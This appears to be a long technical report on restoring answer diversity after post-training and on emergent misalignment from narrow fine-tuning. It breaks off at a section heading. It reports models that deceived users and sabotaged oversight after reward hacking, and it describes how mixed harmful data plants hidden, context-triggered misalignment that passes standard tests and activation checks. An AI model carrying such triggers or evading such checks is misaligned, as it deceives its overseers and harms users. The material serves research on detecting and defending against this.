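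## Can training bring back variety in a model's answers?

A model can regain its lost abilities and still give almost the same answer every time. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model ten times to invent a monster for an underground game world. Each answer was acceptable by itself, but all ten monsters were translucent child spirits, with names such as Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer. Training can restore much of the lost variety if developers have a source of different answers, though ordinary human ratings are a poor source of them.

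### Why reward training favours a few answers

Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*/β), as explained earlier. The ratio between two answers is therefore

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2\mid x)}\;=\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

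In the earlier example of two equally likely answers whose scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their shared probability with β = 0.1 and 99% with β = 0.02. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that developers often use β = 0.001, which makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.1, which may only be noise in the reward model, is then enough to eliminate an answer.

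Rewarding correct answers equally does not even out how often the model gives them either. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, which the reference model gives 9% and 1% of the time. Training that removes all the wrong answers leaves them at 90% and 10%, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is often the optimal solution to the training objective, so better algorithms, more data or more computation would not prevent it.

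Real training usually stops well short of that solution. When Karouzos and colleagues measured differences in meaning across 15 tasks, versions of Olmo 3 trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of its variety on average. The two finished models that had also been through SFT and DPO kept 38% and 34%. Most of the loss in the model that kept 38% came from SFT on 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Narrow example data can therefore reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does. It can also introduce particular habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story elements, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

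### Measuring variety

*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) describes NoveltyBench, a widely used test that draws ten answers to each prompt, groups those that are equivalent, and counts the groups. Scores range from 1, when all ten answers are equivalent, to 10, when all are different. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the answers are spread. If a model tells five jokes twice each, the entropy is 1.61 nats. If it tells one joke six times and four others once each, there are still five distinct jokes, but the entropy is 1.23 nats.

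Counting different words can be a misleading way to measure variety. Karouzos and colleagues' score for varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the Olmo 3 base model and the finished reasoning model, even though the stories became much less varied in meaning. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues also found, in *Diverse, not Short*, that common measures of variety favour shorter answers.

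For problems with checkable answers, researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They sample *n* attempts at a problem, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k\;=\;1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts chosen from the *n* are all wrong. Researchers then average pass@*k* over the problems.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 10% of the time, and after training it solves half of them every time and the rest never. Its pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt, rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@16, the average chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, falls from 81% to 50%. Training has made the model's most common approach more reliable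 and removed alternatives that occasionally worked where that approach fails.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this pattern as frequent when models train on checkable rewards, though the loss can be small. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics with GRPO. On HMMT, a difficult competition, pass@1 rose from 1.3% to 7.1% while pass@128 fell from 27.1% to 26.7%. But averaged over four sets of competition problems, pass@128 rose from 50.2% to 53.4%.

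### Rewarding answers that differ

Li and Zhang's team, at Meta, developed a method called DARLING that makes variety part of the reward. In its chat experiments, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them mean the same thing. With *n* answers in the group, the reward for answer *i* is

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x,y_i)\;=\;r(x,y_i)\times\frac{\text{number of other answers that differ from }y_i}{n-1}$$

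Suppose two of four jokes use the same pun and all four have a quality score of 0.9. The two that share the pun each get a reward of 0.6, and the other two each get 0.9. An unusual joke with a quality score of 0.1 gets at most 0.1, so a joke can't get a high reward just by being different.

The team trained two Llama chat models and measured their variety on NoveltyBench and their quality on AlpacaEval:

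| Model | Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | GRPO, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING also beat GRPO in mathematics. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average pass@1 was 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and its pass@128 was 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. The researchers think that rewarding variety made the model try more approaches during training, which helped it find better ones.

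The result depends on how training uses the reward. Restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which DARLING leaves out, reduced the smaller Llama model's number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. A variety reward that needed less compute, which counted four-word sequences not found in the other answers, led to over-optimisation. The mathematics model often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was.

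Both Llama models had already been through post-training, so the experiment was also a mild test of whether training can restore variety. Variety increased in the larger model but barely increased in the smaller one. DARLING can only strengthen answers that already appear in the model's own samples, which limits how much variety it can restore to a badly narrowed model.

### Changing what training aims for

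GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. Developers set a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that meet it, the one the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, *z*. Every good answer *y* then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)\;=\;r(z)+\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

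Substituting this into the formula for the best policy cancels π_ref(*y*). In the example with solutions at 9% and 1%, if both have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the rarer solution's reward rises to 1.22, just enough for an even split. But the method equalises the probabilities of texts rather than ideas, so an idea that can be worded in many ways still gets a larger share.

In a simple test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2 at random. With ordinary rewards, all but one run settled on a single number, while many runs with MARA came close to an even split.

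The gains on open-ended questions were modest. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 4.01 distinct answers before training and 3.96 after GRPO. With two versions of MARA, it gave 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. On a separate measure of differences in meaning, both MARA versions scored lower than the starting model, at 0.186 and 0.193 compared with 0.220.

Researchers disagree about the role of the KL divergence. Training with the usual KL penalty amounts to minimising the policy's divergence from the best policy, averaged over the policy's own answers. Good answers that the policy has stopped giving barely affect this average, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues blame it for the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore approximates the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the best policy's answers and heavily penalises the trained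 policy for missing them.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model would reach the same target either way, and that the target is usually too concentrated. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models too inflexible to represent the ideal target, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In such models, a weak KL penalty pushes the policy towards a handful of valid answers. The two explanations therefore apply to different situations, and a real model could have both problems.

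Other recent methods change the reward more directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so an outcome earns less each time as it becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's final probability is proportional to its original reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one policy to vary its answers according to a numbered token in the prompt, and rewards differences only when the answers meet a quality threshold.

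### Starting from a narrowed model

Samuel and colleagues set out to repair finished chat models. Their method, REDIPO, takes the missing answers from the base model:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the chat model.
2. Have the chat model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the subject.
3. Discard unsafe answers and those that follow the instructions poorly.
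4. Pair answers with similar quality scores, and label the one less like the rest as the preferred answer.
5. Keep the quarter of the pairs with the largest difference in variety, and train the chat model on them with DPO.

The matching in step 4 means that the preference mostly reflects variety and not quality. The table gives the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Base | Chat | Chat after ordinary DPO | Chat after REDIPO |
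|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |

REDIPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the difference in variety between the base and chat models. Some of the rest was not worth recovering, since the base models met the requirements of only 9–35% of prompts on an instruction-following test. On the same test, the repaired Qwen and Olmo models did about as well as before or slightly better, while Llama fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. Direct requests for harmful content succeeded slightly less often on all three repaired models.

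When the researchers chose pairs at random, Olmo reached only 5.76 distinct answers, so most of the gain came from preferring unusual answers. Matching for quality also matters. DDPO, a method that gives more weight to varied winning answers, reached 6.83 distinct answers on Qwen, compared with 5.88 for REDIPO trained on prompts from the same source. But DDPO scored 56.6% on instruction following, compared with 81.7% for REDIPO, and 29.6% of harmful requests succeeded with DDPO, compared with 7.5% with REDIPO.

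Olmo 3's training restored some variety unintentionally. Its developers began SFT of the general chat model from the narrowed reasoning model, using examples from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues found that this recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO training then removed an amount equal to 23% of the base model's variety, so the next stage of training may undo such a recovery.

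Some of the variety is still available without retraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, and reported that this recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety in one experiment. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, put some of the base model's layers back into chat models, which made creative writing 42.5% more varied on average and lowered quality scores by 2.1%. Both results suggest that post-training suppresses many alternatives without erasing them.

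### Does more human feedback help?

More ratings of the usual kind may make the problem worse, because people tend to prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The paper describes the learned reward as true quality plus α ln π_ref(*y* | *x*), where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The best policy then becomes

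$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

If α equals β, training squares the reference probabilities, so two equally good answers that started at 90% and 10% end up at about 99% and 1%. The fitted values of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, but they come from per-token averages and cannot be used directly in this formula for whole answers. As with the copying that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded, more comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce the preference. Raters who compare two answers also cannot tell that the model has already given the preferred one many times.

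Training on human ratings of creativity can make a model's answers more varied. *Creative Preference Optimization* trained models on more than 200,000 human-written responses and ratings from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. In both automated and human evaluations, the trained models gave more novel and varied answers than strong alternatives, including GPT-4o, while keeping quality high.

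People can also supply answers instead of ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) used SFT to train four small chat models on individual people's responses to three large opinion surveys. They measured the chance that two answers to the same question would match, then divided the model's figure by the figure for people from the same demographic group. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices.

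Three of the four models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Supervised fine-tuning can preserve minority answers because they stay in the training data in proportion to the number of people who gave them, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons may learn to score the majority's answer higher.

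Smaller data sets could do harm. The fourth model started close to the human level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in training before recovering. The surveys also offered a fixed list of answers, which a few thousand examples cover far more easily than they cover the possible stories about a monster.

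## Can retraining undo broad misalignment learned from a narrow task, and does it stay undone?

A small amount of correct training data can make a broadly misaligned model behave well again on ordinary questions, but the repair may be incomplete. Some misbehaviour can reappear when a prompt resembles the harmful training data, and training on new harmful data can undo the repair.

### How misbehaviour spreads from a narrow task

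Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, in the insecure-code experiment mentioned earlier. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

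In control experiments, training on secure answers to the same requests did not make the model broadly misaligned. Neither did training on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from the intentions an answer implies. Insecure code probably implies harmful intent when someone hides it in a stranger's program, but not when a teacher has asked for it as an example.

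In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect in many other subjects. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about topics such as health, law and personal finance, and every data set made it broadly misaligned. A version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are harder for a developer to spot.

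Reinforcement learning could also cause broad misalignment. The reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned on unrelated questions after it was rewarded for inaccurate answers. Models that learned to cheat on real programming problems did not become broadly malicious, but they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. A model that exploits a faulty reward may therefore pick up other bad behaviour, and correcting the reward would not automatically remove it.

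### Re-alignment in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues tested whether further training could repair the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, counting answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

After 35 steps, retraining on secure code had reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer, and retraining on health advice had reduced it to 0.5%. The paper reports 120 samples, though 35 steps of four examples make 140. Either figure is about 2% of the number of examples that caused the misalignment.

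A wider set of tests showed a less complete recovery. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while good data from the original subject does more to correct the narrow habit. A company that had damaged a coding assistant would therefore do better to retrain it on secure code.

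Training on harmless data does not always reduce misalignment. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained without safety data, sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users, and training it on ordinary human-written data made this worse. The standard GPT-4o also became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after five to ten training steps on human-written data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* when they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

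GPT-4o itself generated the correct answers in Wang and colleagues' data sets, which may partly explain why the repair worked so well. Training on answers close to a model's usual style should disturb the rest of its behaviour less, as in the distillation experiments.

Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to this type of misalignment. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models deliberately trained to answer unsafe questions. They found that re-alignment only partly restored safety, often reduced general ability and became harder over repeated rounds.

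### Why so little data can be enough

Wang and colleagues use personas to explain both the damage and the quick repair. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) introduces the idea that a language model learns patterns of behaviour as well as facts, and can act like different types of people. Pretraining text includes villains, swindlers and satirists who give terrible advice on purpose, and a model must be able to imitate them to predict this text well.

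Suppose developers train the model on thousands of insecure programs. One way to make those programs more probable is to strengthen a character who would write them. That character would also lie and recommend crimes, so the model's behaviour changes far outside programming. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment on one subject, takes a smaller change to the weights, and is more stable.

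To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what one represents by looking at the texts that activate it. The search went as follows:

1. Measure each feature's average activity on the test prompts before and after the harmful training.
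2. Keep the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity increased most.
3. Add each of these features to the original model's activations and see whether it misbehaves.
4. Subtract each feature from the misaligned models' activations and see whether they improve.

The strongest result came from a feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. Several other strong features represented sarcasm. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning before answering.

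The harmful training also made some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports using the same search to find them. Many were connected with explaining things or giving advice. The feature whose activity had fallen most is normally most active just as an assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. However, suppressing features of this kind in the original model often had little effect. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive the misbehaviour, while the assistant features protect against it.

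On this account, a repair only has to make the model favour a helpful character that it already knows how to play, so it does not have to reteach good behaviour topic by topic. Examples from any subject would work, as long as they fit the helpful character better than the bad one. The evidence can build up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model starts with a 95% chance of playing the bad character, and each correct answer is 1.2 times as probable under the helpful character as under the bad one. If training changed the odds by that factor each time, 50 examples would reduce the chance of the bad character to about 0.2%. Real training does not follow this rule exactly.

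*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead adopts the forgetting explanation mentioned earlier, describing narrow training as eroding safety alignment. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of that explanation. They used wrong advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. It became about as misaligned as the standard model, even though it had never been trained to refuse harmful requests and so had no such training to forget.

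The model had learned to be a helpful assistant, though, and the weakened assistant features suggest that training on bad advice can damage this, so both explanations may be partly right. Adding back just one feature restored good behaviour, so the assistant character was suppressed rather than erased, like many of the abilities that retraining can recover.

### Answer length and a second round of bad advice

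Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether re-alignment is as quick and stable as it looks. They prepared 6,000 financial questions, each with a responsible answer and a risky one, and trained Qwen2.5-14B in three phases. Some runs trained on risky answers, then responsible ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. They repeatedly paused training to collect 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment.

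At first the results looked even better than OpenAI's. Training on bad advice made misalignment jump, but it fell sharply within 40 good examples. The model then stayed aligned when the researchers trained it on bad advice again, so the brief retraining seemed to have made it resistant to further misalignment.

The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the two sets similar in length, the second phase of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar patterns with medical advice.

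Rao and colleagues write in their abstract that the rapid re-alignment also largely disappeared after this correction, but their discussion describes models that could still become misaligned and then aligned again. The conclusion that the repair gave no lasting protection is better supported. The speed of re-alignment is uncertain, so 40 examples is not a reliable rule of thumb.

Length could matter because SFT learns from every token of an answer, so 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they used only one model. Their result is a good reason to match answer lengths in future experiments, but it does not show that re-alignment itself isn't real. Dubiński and colleagues also made three larger misaligned models look well behaved again, using general chat data.

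Other forms of alignment can be just as easy to reverse. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override alignment training done between pretraining and the final stages. The order of training therefore matters, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to be especially careful about the accuracy of data used near the end.

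### Prompts that resemble the harmful data

A repaired model can also misbehave without any new training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. They asked the same eight standard questions, on topics such as boredom and marriage, with and without a system prompt. The prompt told the model to fill in a code template and format its answer as a Python string.

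After retraining on 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also scored about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the code-like system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the ordinary questions alone.

The researchers also tried mixing the insecure code and the chat examples in one data set, which left much more misalignment. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the code-like prompt. This misalignment rarely appeared on ordinary questions. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o's misalignment on them stayed below 0.4%.

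An experiment with recipes shows how a model can learn to separate two contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipe requests, 20% of which were for fish or seafood. All the fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous, and all the others were safe. To predict every answer well, the model must learn to give poisonous recipes only when asked for fish or seafood, since neither behavior alone fits all the data.

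The signal then affected answers on topics well beyond cooking. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, compared with none for the ordinary version of the question.

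Dubiński and colleagues explain such results by dividing what the model learns into a general tendency and one that depends on context. A simple formula, which is not theirs, can express the idea:

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}\;=\;e^{\,a\,+\,b\,c(x)}$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the chance of a misaligned answer to prompt *x*, and *c*(*x*) is 1 if the prompt looks like code and 0 otherwise. *a* represents the general tendency to give misaligned answers, and *b* the extra effect of a code-like prompt. Mixed training lowers the chance of a misaligned answer on chat prompts and raises it on code prompts. A low *a* with a high *b* produces both effects.

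Chat training after the insecure code is different because every prompt has *c*(*x*) = 0. It lowers *a*, which reduces misbehaviour everywhere, but provides no training signal to change *b*. In the original experiments, about 20% of answers were misaligned on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked code, so the code-like context multiplied the odds of misalignment by about seven. If *b* stayed the same while chat training cut the ordinary rate to 0.04%, the formula would predict a rate of 0.3% under the code-like prompt, compared with the measured 0.41%. In the mixed data with 20% insecure code, the context multiplied the odds by more than 70.

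The comparison is rough because the experiments used different code-like prompts and the repaired model gave very few bad answers. Still, it suggests that later chat training weakens the misbehaviour in both contexts, whereas mixing teaches the model to behave differently in each.

Measurements of activations inside models may partly explain why the code-like prompt has this effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared activations on the prompts used for harmful training with activations on unrelated test prompts. The more the two overlapped before training, the more similarly training tended to shift them. A question in a code template probably overlaps more with requests for code than the same question does in plain English. This correlation does not prove that the overlap causes the misbehaviour to spread.

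### How much does 0.41% matter?

The figure comes from 2,400 answers, with 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs. About ten of them were misaligned, compared with about one on the ordinary questions. In one of the repaired models, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. With so few cases, "ten times the ordinary rate" is imprecise.

The effect is probably real, however. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also saw the pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of chat data. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misbehaviour remained even after about 43,000 chat examples.

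For many purposes, this would still count as a successful repair, because chat training removed nearly all the misbehaviour even in the context where it had been most common. The remaining risk depends on how the company uses the model. A general chatbot rarely has to answer personal questions as Python strings, but almost every prompt to a coding assistant contains code. At a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.41% would mean about 4,100 bad answers. The true number would probably be lower, because the test questions are designed to invite bad answers and most programming requests are not. However, the test does not measure whether the model still writes insecure code.

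The larger difficulty is that the developers of a real product may not know which prompts to test. Dubiński and colleagues knew what the harmful data looked like, but a company whose training set contains a few thousand bad examples from an outside supplier may not know that fish or Python strings trigger the misbehaviour. The researchers also cite earlier work in which chat-style feedback training corrected a model's behaviour in chat but not in other settings. In another earlier experiment, misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained models to show in response to a trigger could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts.

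When developers do know the trigger, they can train against it directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that collects a model's good answers without the trigger, then trains the model to give those answers when the trigger is present. This training favors a smaller *b* in the formula. The paper also covers paraphrases of the trigger, since a repair that worked for only one exact wording would be of little use.

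### Defences during the harmful training

Developers can avoid some of these problems by preventing broad misalignment in the first place. Kaczér and colleagues had in mind companies that let customers train a model on their own data, where the company cannot inspect every example. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful data sets, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice, and tried several defences:

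- The **KL penalty** keeps the model's answer probabilities on the training data close to the original model's.
- **Feature matching** (LDIFS) keeps the model's activations close to the original ones.
- A **persona vector** adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. With the direction already present, training has less reason to move the weights that way.
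- **Inoculation prompting** works similarly but uses words, with a system prompt that tells the model to be evil during training.
- **Interleaving** mixes in examples of good behaviour, equal here to 5% of the training data.

The researchers also developed a way to choose the good examples. For each one, they calculated the average loss per token under the aligned model, *L*_good, and under models they had deliberately misaligned, *L*_bad. They then ranked the examples by

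$$s\;=\;\frac{L_{\text{bad}}-L_{\text{good}}}{L_{\text{good}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that stops examples with an unusually low *L*_good from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write the answer, so training on it pushes against misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

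The table gives averages over the four data sets. A good defence has low figures in the first two columns. The third shows how much of the narrow task the model learned, so it should stay close to the figure for no defence. The narrow task was harmful here, but it represents any legitimate task that a customer wants to teach the model.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject |
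|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature matching | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

On average, using selected examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3%, and using the persona vector reduced it by 96.6%. Only the selected examples did so without weakening what the model learned about the training subject. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the methods may not be meaningful.

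The KL penalty can also stop a model from learning harmless tasks. One task was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. On the three harder versions, ordinary SFT reached 30–38% accuracy, but adding the penalty kept accuracy at 0–1% because the correct answers were so unlike what the original model would write. On questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, so the penalty may be a problem mainly for unusual tasks.

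The persona vector failed badly in reinforcement learning. A small Qwen model answered 66.3% of arithmetic problems correctly before training and 90.7% after. With the vector, the trained model scored 66.0% at low strength and 38.3% at higher strength, probably because reinforcement learning relies on the model's own answers and the vector interferes with them. Interleaving good examples did not slow learning.

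Kaczér and colleagues conclude that mixing selected examples into the training data is currently the best defence. Dubiński and colleagues object that this method still relies on mixing, which in their experiments left hidden misalignment that appeared when prompts resembled the training data. Selecting better examples may reduce this effect, but good answers to general questions can't confirm that, so the model must also be tested on prompts that resemble the training data. A KL penalty on separate alignment prompts, which did best in the 2025 comparison described earlier, needs the same test. Developers can also end the narrow training sooner, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models often master the task before they become misaligned.

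### When the defence becomes the trigger

With inoculation prompting, the model can learn to misbehave whenever it is given a similar instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The defence greatly reduced misbehaviour when there was no system prompt, but the model gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told it to be "maximally truth-seeking" or direct and honest. These instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

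In a more extreme case, the training data included 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. A model trained on this data without a defence said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested with no system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the researchers put the training prompt back. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back.

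Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. The researchers trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with a system prompt that explained the behaviour. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned once the training prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. This advantage did not appear in every model they tried.

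Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers that another model had produced without reasoning first. This fell to 6.3% when the other model had reasoned but the researchers removed its reasoning from the data, and to 3.1% when they left it in. The reasoning often described the user as wanting a wrong answer, which gives DeepSeek-V3.1 an innocent explanation for the behaviour, much as the teacher's request did for insecure code.

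These findings matter for real products because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and includes reasoning, so it should be less prone to the problem than the training in most of these experiments. However, Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Looking for traces inside the model

Measurements of a model's activations might find a hidden trigger that tests of behaviour miss. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that narrow training can be surprisingly easy to detect this way. They ran the original and trained versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then amplified this difference while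 the trained model answered ordinary requests.

The answers came to resemble the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk to increase returns. An AI agent with access to such answers worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 attempts.

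The traces seem to come from overfitting to data on a single topic. In small models that had learned invented facts, adding one ordinary web text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of web text and training examples, the agent could no longer reliably identify what the models had been trained on. Mixing sometimes made the models learn the facts less well, but this loss was often much smaller than the reduction in the traces.

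Mixing in unrelated data hides the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, it also left far more conditional misalignment than later chat training did. A model could therefore pass both the standard questions and a check of its activations on random text, yet still misbehave when a prompt looks like code.

Measuring a specific feature may work better. Wang and colleagues found that the activity of the toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Developers could measure the same feature in a re-aligned model, using general questions and prompts from every subject in the training data.

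An easier check is to ask the model about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after the harmful training than they did before it or after re-alignment. Like the standard questions, however, these ratings may miss hidden behaviour if the model is asked in a plain chat with nothing to trigger that behaviour.

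## When is it better to go back, stop earlier or edit the weights than to retrain?

Going back to an earlier version, stopping training sooner and editing the weights usually require far fewer resources than the repairs described so far, so retraining is worthwhile only if it gives better results. The choice depends on how much of the narrow training is worth keeping and whether the damage can be separated from it.

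### Going back

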